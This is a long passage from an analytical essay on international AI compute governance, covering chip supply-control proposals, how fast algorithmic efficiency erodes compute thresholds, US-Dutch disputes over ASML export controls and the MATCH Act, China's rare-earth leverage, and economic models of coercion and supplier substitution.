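Another drawback is that the scheme would create a hierarchy of states. Critics have long said that the Non-Proliferation Treaty unfairly divides states into those that may have a dangerous technology and those that may not, and Belfield accepts that they could say the same of his scheme. He mentions the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia as large chip importers that might resent it. His main answer is that chip controls already affect the whole world and will continue because both American parties strongly support them. He may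 be right that the controls will continue, but that gives Saudi Arabia no reason to think the arrangement is fair.

Finally, China could see the Agreement as hostile. Belfield replies that the controls of the time cut China off from advanced chips altogether, while his scheme would let it regain access in return for verifiable assurances. But he also thinks the AI agency would more likely consist of American allies without China. China would then have to satisfy inspectors from rival countries, under rules it had no part in writing. It seems unlikely to accept this unless it needs the chips very badly.

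### Jurisdictional certification and the Pause Button

The earlier *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than companies or individual AI systems. The organisation would check whether a state's oversight of AI met international standards. Other states would enforce the standards by banning imports of goods whose supply chains used AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to export specialised hardware to those jurisdictions.

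Unlike Belfield's scheme, which relies only on what the suppliers sell, the import ban relies on what other countries buy. Third countries such as India or Brazil could therefore help enforce it as well as obey it, even without making advanced chips. But the ban also requires more of them to take part, since it would do little if most large markets ignored it. It would also be hard for customs officers to apply, because they couldn't tell by inspecting a car whether an uncertified AI model had helped design it.

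The Pause Button proposal, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, instead sets out how governments could stop every training run above some limit, including runs in the supplier states. Its example limits are 10²⁵ operations for a training run and 10²⁰ operations per second for a computing cluster, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. Besides the registry and customer checks, the toolkit includes quotas on chip production and chips that have a built-in cap on operations, need a licence to keep running, or can connect only to a fixed set of partners.

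Supplier states could impose several of these measures on foreign buyers without asking them. But production quotas would reduce Nvidia's and TSMC's sales, and a limit on all large training runs would bind American developers first, so the suppliers' consent matters most here. The proposal explicitly does not assume that the political will exists, and it treats international consensus as something governments still have to build.

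| Proposal | What a state outside the rules loses | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | export markets, and possibly AI hardware | large importing states, ideally chip suppliers too |
| Secure Chips Agreement | large purchases of advanced AI chips | the chip-supplying states |
| Pause Button | the ability to do very large training runs | chip-supplying states, which also limit themselves |

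### How fast a country's share shrinks

Suppose a country holds 10% of the world's AI compute when the suppliers cut it off. Its own stock stays the same, while everyone else's triples each year. After *t* years, its share is

share = 10 ÷ (10 + 90 × 3ᵗ)

This gives 3.6% after one year and 1.2% after two. Nobody has to switch off or confiscate anything for this to happen.

Tripling is close to the actual rate. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would cut the country's share to 1.0% after two years. A summary of that research, *global ai compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), gives a 90% confidence interval of 2.7 to 4.1, which would put the share between 0.7% and 1.5%.

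More recent growth has been slower. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* puts growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold in the latest year. At that rate, the country would have 1.6% after two years. Growth in chip sales has slowed too. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of newly sold chips grew roughly sixfold in 2023, but Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* finds growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Slower sales growth eventually slows growth in the total stock, so 2.6 is probably the better figure for the next two years.

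The example assumes that the country gets no new chips. If it doubled its stock each year with home-made, smuggled or older chips, its share would still fall from 10% to about 6% after two years at the 2.6-fold rate. To keep its 10%, its stock would have to grow as fast as everyone else's.

Counting operations may understate the loss. Li finds that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold in the year that raw compute grew 2.6-fold. At that rate, the country would have about 0.5% of this capacity after two years. The loss would be smaller if some of the improvement came from software that also runs on old chips.

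So the fourth premise holds up well if "behind" means behind other countries. That qualification is needed because better algorithms let the old chips do more than they could before the ban.

### What better algorithms do to the ceiling

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how quickly algorithms reduce the need for compute. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model, and related this score to training compute:

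capability = k × ln(training operations) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's LLaMA, because models in the same generation share a training method. The average value of k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year. Dividing 0.297 by 0.168 gives 1.77, which is how far the natural logarithm of training compute can fall each year without loss of capability. Since e^1.77 is about 6, reaching a given level of capability takes about a sixth as much compute as it did the year before.

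A result that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take about 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two years. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range from 1 (no improvement) to 50, and the answer changes a lot across that range:

| Yearly efficiency gain | Operations needed after two years | H100s needed for a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10²⁶ | about 32,000 |
| 4-fold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | about 2,000 |
| 6-fold | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | about 900 |
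| 20-fold | 2.5 × 10²³ | about 80 |
| 50-fold | 4 × 10²² | about 13 |

The 4-fold row uses the estimate from LLaMA 2, and the 20-fold row uses the one from LLaMA 3.1. Ho and colleagues are more suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 figure, which they cannot explain. But even with the 4-fold estimate, a country that could not have assembled enough chips at the start of the ban might well have enough two years later.

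The same equation gives a rough estimate of how far a country would fall behind the frontier if it could not increase its training compute. If frontier training runs keep growing fivefold a year, the extra compute adds 0.168 × ln 5, or about 0.27, to capability each year. Better algorithms add about 0.30. The total of 0.57 is close to the 0.55 a year that Ho and colleagues measured, so compute and algorithms each account for roughly half of recent progress. A country that started level with the frontier and learned every new algorithm, but could never do a larger training run, would advance about half as fast as the frontier. After two years it would be about a year behind, but well ahead of where anyone was when the ban began.

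Denial can therefore preserve and even widen a lead, but it does not permanently limit what a country can do. A supplier that wants its own AI to stay ahead can benefit a lot from denial, but one that wants to keep a country from gaining a particular capability, such as help with designing biological weapons, can only delay it.

A cut-off country may well do worse than this. Ho and colleagues assume that new algorithms help small training runs as much as large ones, but they did not have enough data to test that assumption. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many improvements do little at small scale and much more at large scale. In his hypothetical example, a technique improves efficiency 1.1-fold in a run of 10²⁰ operations and fourfold in one of 10²⁵. A country limited to small runs would miss much of the benefit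 of these improvements.

Researchers also need chips to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. By that formula, a country with as many researchers as its rival but a tenth of the research compute would improve its algorithms only about 35% as fast. This handicap applies to methods the country has to discover for itself. It can still copy published methods, and distil a stronger model if it can get access to one.

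### Anthropic's figures and the choice of threshold

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). He attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress and called training compute an insufficient indicator of what a model can do.

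In 2024 Belfield described 10²⁶ operations as the emerging threshold for extra scrutiny and said governments meant to raise it over time, so that it would apply only to a small number of frontier systems. Anthropic has since asked for a lower threshold. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company treated 10²⁶ as a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). McCandlish thinks the change might affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

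A regulator who wants to cover only the largest developers has to raise the threshold as training runs grow, while one who wants to cover every model with a certain dangerous ability has to lower it as algorithms improve. The Pause Button proposal takes the second approach and recommends regular reviews by an expert panel, which would tighten the limit whenever a model matched earlier performance with less compute. Broad capability tests would show when that had happened.

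Lower thresholds make supply control harder because they bring smaller purchases within its scope. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes only about 3,200 H100s for 90 days. Belfield's scheme restricts large accumulations of chips, and the threshold for "large" would have to keep falling. He also thinks institutions like the one he proposes could take years or decades to build. With a sixfold yearly gain, the compute needed for a given result would fall almost 8,000-fold in five years. That rate may not last, but even a much lower one would weaken a fixed limit.

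Within a day, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's figures really bad news for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. Its example was Plan A, a proposal that would let developers publish new algorithms on the assumption that inspectors were watching every cluster large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, inspectors will not be watching some of them. Another commenter concluded that secret projects must be easier than the plan's designers had assumed, so a pause could not last as long.

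Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. Anthropic's statement covers "most" of its 2026 models, so the strongest may have used more. He guessed that Claude Fable 5.0 might have taken 3 × 10²⁶ operations. If newer methods are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations, and matching its successors would take more. His figures are guesses, but his reasoning is sound that a threshold can cover the models that worry people most even if it misses most new ones.

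Belfield wrote in 2024 that his scenarios would be "much less motivating" if algorithms improved significantly. They have, but leading developers still want far more chips. Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Even a developer that trains its models efficiently needs chips to run experiments and serve customers, and would suffer if its suppliers refused to sell.

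## Whether the supplier states agree with one another

The case for enforcing rules through supply assumes that the supplier states act together, because none of them controls enough of the chain to enforce them alone. An Nvidia chip is an American design that a Taiwanese factory prints with Dutch machines, and most of the memory beside it comes from South Korea. If the United States alone stopped selling to China, Chinese firms would lose Nvidia's chips and American factory tools, but they could still buy lithography machines from the Netherlands and Japan and memory from South Korea. In 2022 an American official told Reuters that the new controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us", according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*.

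Washington needs little agreement from other countries to control finished AI chips, because the leading designers are American. It needs South Korea's cooperation for high-bandwidth memory and, above all, the Netherlands' for lithography. The Dutch government can stop EUV sales to China by itself, and could resume them if it faced no outside pressure. Washington has tried both persuading the Dutch to pass their own controls and applying American law directly to ASML.

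### How American law reaches products made abroad

Export controls normally apply to goods leaving a country. ASML assembles its machines in the Netherlands, so one that it sells to a factory in Shanghai need never pass through an American port. The foreign direct product rule gets round this by giving the Bureau of Industry and Security authority over some foreign products that depend on American technology. In simplified form, the bureau asks three questions:

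1. Does the rule cover this type of product, such as an advanced chip or a chipmaking tool?
2. Does the product have the required link to American technology? Usually this means that it came directly out of American software or technology, or out of a factory whose essential equipment did.
3. Is it going to a country or company that the rule names?

If the answer to each question is yes, the seller needs an American licence, even if neither the seller nor the product has ever been in the United States.

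The Chinese company Huawei designed its own phone chips, and TSMC made them in Taiwan. In 2020, a new version of the rule covered these chips because TSMC's factories used American tools, so TSMC stopped supplying Huawei.

In December 2024 the bureau made the required link much looser for chipmaking tools. A foreign tool now qualifies if it contains any American-origin chip, including any chip made with American machines. CSIS concludes that this covers effectively every chip in the world. One ordinary controller chip is therefore enough for a lithography machine to qualify.

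American officials can fine ASML or cut it off from American parts and software, though they cannot seize a machine in the Netherlands. ASML makes the light sources for its machines in San Diego. The rule works on ASML because, like a chip buyer facing a chip ban, the company can't easily replace what it would lose.

The December 2024 rule exempted tools shipped from about 30 countries, including the Netherlands and Japan but not South Korea or Taiwan. Washington exempted governments it trusted to run comparable controls, and the exemption gave them a reason to do so. Washington probably also wanted to avoid a fight with officials whose help it needed. Dutch licensing officers see what ASML wants to ship and to whom, while American officials rely heavily on what the company and the Dutch government tell them. A hostile government could also forbid its companies to obey US controls, as the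 EU already does for some American sanctions on Cuba and Iran.

The exemption left a gap, because allied controls are narrower than American ones. According to CSIS, no ally has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. The EU and its members also lack anything like the Entity List, the American blacklist of companies. The Netherlands can require a licence for a type of machine and then refuse particular applications, but it keeps no standing list of forbidden Chinese chipmakers. The allies cannot easily close the gap through the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international agreement on exports with both civilian and military uses, because adding an item requires the consent of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years. CSIS also attributes the gap partly to allies being less willing to act.

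### From one blocked machine to hundreds of permitted ones

The Dutch government stopped ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China at the last minute in 2019, under heavy American pressure, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). This was three years before the United States imposed its broad controls on chips and tools. Chinese chipmakers turned to immersion DUV machines, which they could still buy freely.

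The United States acted alone in October 2022 and then asked the Netherlands and Japan to follow. Both did in 2023. The Dutch government used a provision of EU law that lets member states control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. Japan used a 1949 law to require licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment. The controls covered the more advanced immersion machines but not older ones, some of which fabs can also use to make 7 nm chips.

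The United States went further in October 2023 and claimed authority over sales of two of ASML's older immersion lithography machines to certain Chinese fabs. In September 2024 the Netherlands began requiring its own licences for the same two models, so ASML applied to the Dutch government instead of the American one. The Dutch government accepted a control that cost its leading company money, but it wanted to make the licensing decisions itself.

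Chinese buyers still spent more than $13 billion on DUV machines between 2024 and early 2026, according to IO+. Chinese fabs now probably run over 300 of them, and Huawei's AI chips depend on these machines.

### The MATCH Act

Members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) in Congress in April 2026 to bring allied controls into line with American ones. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill as introduced would ban exports of DUV lithography machines to all of China, restrict five Chinese chip companies by name, and give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to extend the foreign direct product rule to their companies.

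The Vandenberg Coalition's *MATCH Act Primer* (2026) supports the bill on the grounds that American toolmakers face restrictions their Dutch and Japanese competitors do not, and that China has exploited the difference to import hundreds of immersion machines. These machines need constant servicing from ASML, and the bill would stop ASML from providing maintenance, software updates or spare parts to the affected Chinese fabs.

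Servicing may matter more than new sales. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough ASML machines for three years of expansion, but that without ASML's maintenance, yields at Chinese fabs would start to fall within 12–18 months. Critics reply that Chinese engineers would take the machines apart, modify them and learn to copy them.

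The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), a revised text, allows more time than the 150 days that press reports still quoted in November. American agencies would have 90 days to list the most important tools and Chinese fabs, and would begin talks with allied governments at once. After 240 days, the agencies would have to certify that every ally had matched the American controls or tell Congress which ones had not. They could extend this deadline once, by up to 60 days. The Commerce Department would then impose American controls on the tools of any ally that had not matched them, for example by withdrawing existing exemptions.

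The Netherlands prefers to judge licence applications case by case, but the revised text leaves little room for this because it requires a presumption of denial for sales to the listed fabs. It also requires Washington to reimpose its controls within 60 days if an ally later weakens its own, even if the only change is in how officials handle applications. American officials would in effect be assessing Dutch licensing decisions. The text also has a commercial purpose, since it forbids any extension that would harm American companies' technological lead over allied competitors.

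European governments objected strongly. On 18 November, Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026) quoted the Dutch foreign ministry as calling extraterritorial measures "unacceptable between partners". Foreign minister Tom Berendsen repeated the objection a week later in Beijing. At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands, and trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). The Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, and Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). The quotations in these two Chinese state media reports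 match Dutch and European coverage, although Chinese state media have an interest in reporting quarrels between Western allies.

Šefčovič also insisted that EU controls had "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). But the bill's supporters complain mostly about legal sales, which his claim doesn't address. The Netherlands could enforce its rules perfectly and still let China buy machines that an American company could not sell.

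ASML has a lot of money at stake in China. The country provided 33% of the company's €32.7 billion in revenue in 2025, or about €10.8 billion, although *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe* (Reiners, 2026) puts the share at around a fifth. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, warned that a full servicing ban could cut revenue by 14–15%, according to IO+. That would be almost €5 billion, far more than the $1–1.5 billion that people usually cite for ASML's service revenue in China, so Dassen's estimate probably includes lost machine sales.

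The bill looked unlikely to pass until November 2026, when a scandal over Nvidia chips smuggled to China weakened Jensen Huang, the company's chief executive and until then the most influential opponent of tighter controls. On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, backed a group of chip bills for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last that congressional leaders needed to attach three such bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Reiners had named the MATCH Act as one of the three. As of 4 December, Congress had not released the final text, so it was unclear which deadline allies would face. Reiners expects the White House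 to have discretion over how aggressively it applies the law, and President Trump has tried to stay on good terms with Beijing.

### American sales of H20 and H200 chips

The US government is asking ASML to give up sales in China while letting Nvidia sell there. It has also reversed its policy on Nvidia's chips several times.

After the first controls in October 2022, Nvidia sold China slightly weaker chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that these offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability" and restricted them in October 2023. Nvidia then designed the H20 to fit within the new limits. The H20 had about 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, but its memory was faster, so it was much better suited to answering users than to training large models.

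In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, which halted sales. In July it promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers for a 25% share. The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and more than six times as fast as the H20, which the administration had blocked eight months earlier. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* says that the administration had not substantively updated its controls on chips and chipmaking tools since December 2024.

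As of December 2026, Washington was still allowing H200 sales case by case, although Beijing had discouraged Chinese companies from buying Nvidia's chips. Another of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's next generation of chips, Blackwell, for at least 18 months.

There is a respectable argument for selling chips while withholding the tools to make them, as Khan proposed in 2021. But Khan wanted to keep chips from military and other dangerous users, while the Trump administration has also charged a fee for permission to sell them. The fee makes it harder to persuade the Dutch to give up billions of euros for the sake of security. The United States has been more committed to restricting the newest chips than those one generation behind, but even that policy has depended largely on the president's view at the time.

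### China's hold over minerals

The states that supply chips and tools are themselves buyers of Chinese minerals. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals whose most important use is in strong magnets for cars, weapons and industrial machines. It also produces almost all of the world's primary gallium, which goes into radar, lasers and power electronics. Since 2023 it has restricted these exports in several rounds:

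| Date | What China restricted | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | gallium and germanium, by requiring export licences | kept its controls and tightened them in October |
| December 2024 | gallium, germanium and antimony, by banning sales to the United States | kept its new controls on tools and memory |
| April 2025 | seven rare earths and magnets containing them, by requiring licences | allowed H20 sales again and lifted new limits on chip-design software |
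| October 2025 | five more rare earths, and some foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths | suspended for a year a rule covering subsidiaries of blacklisted companies |

China gained little by restricting gallium exports, perhaps because buyers had stocks and most AI chips are made of silicon. Rare-earth magnets gave it far more leverage. Some European car-parts factories stopped production within about two months of the April 2025 restrictions, whereas a ban on chipmaking tools takes years to have its full effect. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that Washington had made H20 sales part of its deal over magnets. The restrictions were also part of a wider tariff dispute, so it is hard to tell how much the minerals alone contributed to each concession.

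China's October 2025 measure copied the American method by requiring licences for certain foreign-made goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. China suspended it for a year after Trump met Xi Jinping at the end of that month, in the same deal that brought the American suspension.

The Netherlands has backed down too, in a dispute over a different product. In September 2025 the Dutch government used an emergency order to take control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company in Nijmegen that makes simple chips for cars. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, carmakers began to run short of chips, and the Dutch minister suspended the order in November. Reiners expects China would readily punish the Netherlands as a warning to others if ASML stopped servicing its machines in China.

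If the MATCH Act passes, ASML may also have to break either its Chinese service contracts or American law. In April 2026, China issued regulations that provide for countermeasures against foreign laws that reach unlawfully beyond their own borders. IO+ reports that decrees adopted this year threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

China's leverage over minerals will probably fade sooner than the supplier states' leverage over EUV lithography. Other countries have rare-earth deposits, and they can recover gallium while refining aluminium ore. New mines and refineries take years and need buyers willing to pay more than Chinese prices, but the technology is far less demanding than EUV lithography. For now, though, China can do damage faster, a considerable advantage in a negotiation that lasts a few months.

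### Why EUV machines have stayed out of China

Despite these disputes, ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China. The ban has stayed in place through three Dutch prime ministers, three American presidential terms and two rounds of Chinese restrictions on rare earths. The Dutch government's objections to the MATCH Act concern older machines, servicing and who decides. Washington has not traded away the EUV ban, even while allowing sales of better chips to China.

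American pressure explains how the ban began and why allied controls have spread. The Netherlands blocked the 2019 sale under that pressure, and the Dutch and Japanese controls of 2023 followed American ones. It is hard to find a case where an ally tightened its controls first and Washington followed.

A shared view of the threat explains less. The EU says it shares Washington's security aims, according to dpa-AFX's *EU warnt USA vor Zwangsmaßnahmen gegen Chipausrüster* (2026). But Reiners argues that European governments have no interest in undermining China's AI sector and even benefit from Chinese competition with the leading American developers. Europe has become tougher on China mainly because of cheap Chinese exports and its dependence on Chinese supplies. Those worries don't obviously justify a ban on servicing machines that China already has.

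Commercial interest used to matter less for EUV than it does for DUV. In 2019 ASML gave up a future Chinese market for EUV machines, and it can currently sell every one it builds to other customers. But it already has a DUV business in China. The Netherlands accepted some costly limits on DUV machines in 2023 and 2024, so commercial interest alone does not determine its policy, but its resistance has grown as the cost of the limits has risen.

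The most plausible explanation is that American pressure created the agreement and its low cost to ASML helped it last. The MATCH Act would raise that cost and require the Dutch to comply with some rules they hadn't agreed to. ASML would probably obey, at least at first, because it depends on American parts. But it would also have a reason to find other suppliers, and the Dutch government would have less reason to help enforce the rules.

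## Why coercion can create substitutes, in theory and in two earlier embargoes

If American rules push ASML to look for suppliers outside the United States, it will be reacting as many buyers do when a supplier uses their dependence against them. Scholars have studied this reaction mainly in banking and trade. Two older cases offer a test of their theories: China's restrictions on rare earth exports and the United States' refusal to supply India with supercomputers.

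### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes the world economy as a set of networks, in which companies are the points and their dealings with one another are the links. Newcomers tend to connect to the points that already have the most links, because a system that everyone else uses is worth more to them and the companies at its centre learn from all the business that passes through. As a result, a few hubs end up handling most of the traffic. Companies build hubs to save money, but a government with authority over a hub can use it to coerce other states.

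A government can use a hub to watch other states or to shut them out. Farrell and Newman call the first the panopticon effect and the second the chokepoint effect. The United States and its European allies can do both with SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries the messages banks use to arrange international payments. In the chip supply chain, a registry like the one Belfield proposes would gather information, while an export ban shuts buyers out.

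Authority over a hub is useless without laws and agencies to enforce it. SWIFT is in the European Union, but Farrell and Newman find that the EU's financial rules are too fragmented for it to control SWIFT unless all its members agree. The United States has a specialised sanctions office in its Treasury and can act much faster. The same problem arises with chips, where the Netherlands has authority over ASML but no equivalent of the American blacklist or the foreign direct product rule.

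For a state, escaping the chip chokepoints is a harder engineering problem than escaping SWIFT, but an easier diplomatic one. A rival lithography machine is extremely hard to build, but a country that built one could use it at once, whatever other countries did, whereas a rival payment system may be easy to build but is worth little until many banks join.

Farrell and Newman expect hubs to lose power as governments exploit them. States stay in a network while its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, and each use of a hub as a weapon adds to the drawbacks. Even a threat can add to them. After Western governments threatened to cut Russia off from SWIFT in 2014, Vladimir Putin said that more and more countries were setting up alternative payment systems and that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". The American decision in 2018 to cut off ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company,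 appears to have persuaded Beijing that it needed chipmakers of its own.

They think adversaries will usually erode a network slowly. Change could come faster if America's allies turned away, because they control other hubs or could build credible alternatives. By this reasoning, the quarrel with the Netherlands over ASML threatens American power over chips more than anything Brazil or Malaysia is likely to do.

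### Why a buyer might give up a good supplier

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, put the same problem into an economic model. One dominant country sells an input to the rest of the world. Every other country also has a home-made version, which gets better as more local firms use it. Events then happen in a fixed order:

1. Each government decides how far its firms may depend on the dominant country. It can tax or ban the foreign input and subsidise the home-made one, and it cannot change its mind later.
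2. The dominant country makes each foreign buyer a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The buyer must pay a sum and follow instructions about which inputs to use, or lose access.
3. Each buyer accepts or refuses, and then production takes place.

A buyer accepts as long as

value with access − cost of the demands ≥ value without access

This is almost the same condition as the one behind the case for supply control, except that governments act before the threat arrives, so they can change the right-hand side. The gap between the two values is the supplier's power. A supplier can widen it by making its product cheap and discouraging the buyer from making its own. Khan's proposal to sell China chips while denying it the tools to make them would have worked this way. A buyer can narrow the gap by improving its fallback.

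A simplified example shows why the buyer may give up the foreign input entirely. Suppose a country earns 100 a year when it relies on that input. If the supplier then cut it off, it would earn only 60, because it has neglected its own industry. The supplier can therefore demand up to 40. In the basic model it demands the full 40, and the country keeps 60. If the country had instead avoided the input from the start and developed its own industry, it would earn 75. A government that foresees the supplier's demand therefore chooses to develop its own industry. The supplier gets nothing, and the world earns 25 less than it could have.

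Proposition 4 of the paper generalises this result. In the basic model, each government bans the foreign input completely and subsidises the home-made one. The supplier will take the whole benefit of access, so the government cares only about how well the country would do without it. Every purchase from abroad takes business from the home industry, which would leave the country slightly worse off without access.

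When the foreign input is something like a payment system, one country's exit can also encourage others to leave, because the system becomes less useful to the remaining members. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". Everyone, including the dominant country, ends up worse off than if no country had been able to make threats.

Under Proposition 5, the supplier can gain by limiting its own demands. In the example, if it commits to taking only 10, the country keeps 90, which is better than 75. The country therefore continues to buy, and the supplier gets 10 instead of nothing. Any demand below 25 would also keep the country buying. But the supplier could still take 40 once the country has become dependent, so only a commitment that is hard to break will persuade a careful government. Clayton and colleagues suggest that this is one reason powerful states create bodies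 such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) and accept rules that limit their own power.

The formal result is narrower than the example. It applies when the supplier commits to taking a small enough share of what the buyer earns with access, and when the foreign input is clearly better value than the domestic one. Advanced AI chips probably meet the second condition almost everywhere today.

### What a small alternative supplier is worth

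The same paper includes a way to measure how much a cut-off hurts. Suppose a country buys an input from several foreign suppliers, and the one that receives a share *w* of this spending stops selling. The price index of the foreign input, meaning the average cost of getting the same use out of it, is then multiplied by

(1 ÷ (1 − w))^(1 ÷ (s − 1))

Here *s*, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily a buyer can replace one supplier's product with another's. If one supplier's price rises by 1% relative to the others' prices, buyers' purchases from it fall by about *s*% relative to their purchases from the others. The formula requires *s* to be greater than 1.

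The formula comes from a standard model of demand, in which the price index is found by adding one term per supplier and raising the sum to the power −1/(s − 1). Each supplier's share of the sum equals its share of spending, so when a supplier with share w leaves, a fraction 1 − w of the sum remains. Raising that fraction to the same power gives the multiplier.

| Share of foreign supply lost | Price multiplied by, if s = 2 | Price multiplied by, if s = 6 |
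|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 | 2.5 |
| 95% | 20 | 1.8 |
| 85% | 6.7 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.1 |

Clayton and colleagues set s at 6 for goods in general and 1.78 for financial services, which are harder to replace. Chips are goods, but a company that loses access to the best AI chips has few good replacements, so the column for s = 2 is probably the better guide.

In that column, an alternative that reduces the dominant supplier's share from 95% to 85% cuts the price shock by two-thirds. Losing ten points matters much less to a supplier that was never close to a monopoly, because a fall from 60% to 50% only reduces the multiplier from 2.5 to 2. In finance, Clayton and colleagues call a fall in the American-led group of countries' share from 90% to 80% an enormous loss of power. With their value of *s*, the multiplier falls from about 19 to about 8.

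The new supplier doesn't gain the power that the old one loses. If it has 10% of the market and stops selling, prices rise by only about 11% when s = 2. A country that buys a tenth of its chips from China could therefore become much less vulnerable to the United States without becoming very vulnerable to China.

The formula also shows why the last country to join an embargo can matter most. SK Hynix and Samsung together earn about 82% of high-bandwidth memory revenue. If South Korea stopped selling and s = 2, the price would rise about 5.6-fold for a buyer with typical purchases. If the United States then stopped Micron as well, no established foreign supplier would remain, and the formula would give no finite price. EUV lithography is already in this position because ASML is the only seller, so the formula is of little use there unless one counts older lithography methods as a poor substitute.

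A large increase in the price index may cause only a small loss if the country spends little on the input or can readily replace it with home-made products. For chips, the most doubtful assumption is that the remaining suppliers can sell the buyer as much as it wants without raising their prices. This is reasonable for a small country, since a Chinese chipmaker with 5% of the world market might be able to supply everything Malaysia needs. But that chipmaker could not replace Nvidia for every country at once, and if the remaining memory makers were sold out, they could not quickly meet a large buyer's needs.

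### Testing the model against chips

Clayton and colleagues built their basic model around financial services, but its main mechanism also appears in chipmaking. A fab that makes more wafers finds more of the faults in its process, so its yield rises and its costs fall. When a Chinese designer orders from TSMC, SMIC misses the chance to learn from making those chips. A government that expects threats therefore has a reason to send orders to its own chipmakers before they are competitive.

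Most third countries have no chipmaker of their own, so their fallback is close to zero, and no subsidy they can afford would change that soon. In the general version of the model, if a government cannot improve its fallback by changing prices or helping an industry grow, its best policy is to do nothing and accept the supplier's terms. Clayton and colleagues describe complete decoupling as an extreme outcome and expect only a tendency towards it in general. Malaysia or Brazil could more realistically improve its fallback by finding another foreign seller. The model has only one dominant power, so it does not show what happens when a second one competes for the same buyers.

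The supplier in the basic model wants money. Washington's fee on Nvidia's sales to China came close to this, but a requirement to report large training runs may burden a country very little, and the country may even benefit if its neighbours have to follow the same rule. The supplier would then not be taking the whole value of access, and the argument for complete decoupling would fail. The general model includes demands for political concessions, but it does not distinguish demands that help the buyer from those that harm it.

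Even a safety rule that is easy to meet can worry a buyer if the supplier might ask for more later. The written conditions of the Secure Chips Agreement partly address this concern, but trust in them would depend on the supplier states' record. After Washington's reversals on the H20 and the AI Diffusion Framework, a government has little reason to believe that today's conditions will be final.

China could not get an EUV machine by any change in its AI policy. In the model's terms, it already has to rely on its fallback, so it gives up nothing by improving that fallback. A buyer with conditional access at least has that access to lose.

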